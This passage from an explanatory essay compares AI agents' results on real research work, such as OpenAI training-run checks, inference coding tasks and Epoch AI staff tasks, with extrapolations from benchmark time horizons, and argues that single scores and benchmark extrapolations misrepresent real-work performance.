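Results from real work support this distinction. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of several-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single score for AI research would have badly misrepresented their performance on both kinds of work.

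In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used a broad index of benchmark scores to extrapolate an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes there. Much of that gap comes from comparing different models, and the ratio fell to 33 when Naam matched them. Some of the real assignments may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success at any length. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks to ordinary work, even if the exact ratio means little.

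In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's broad index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
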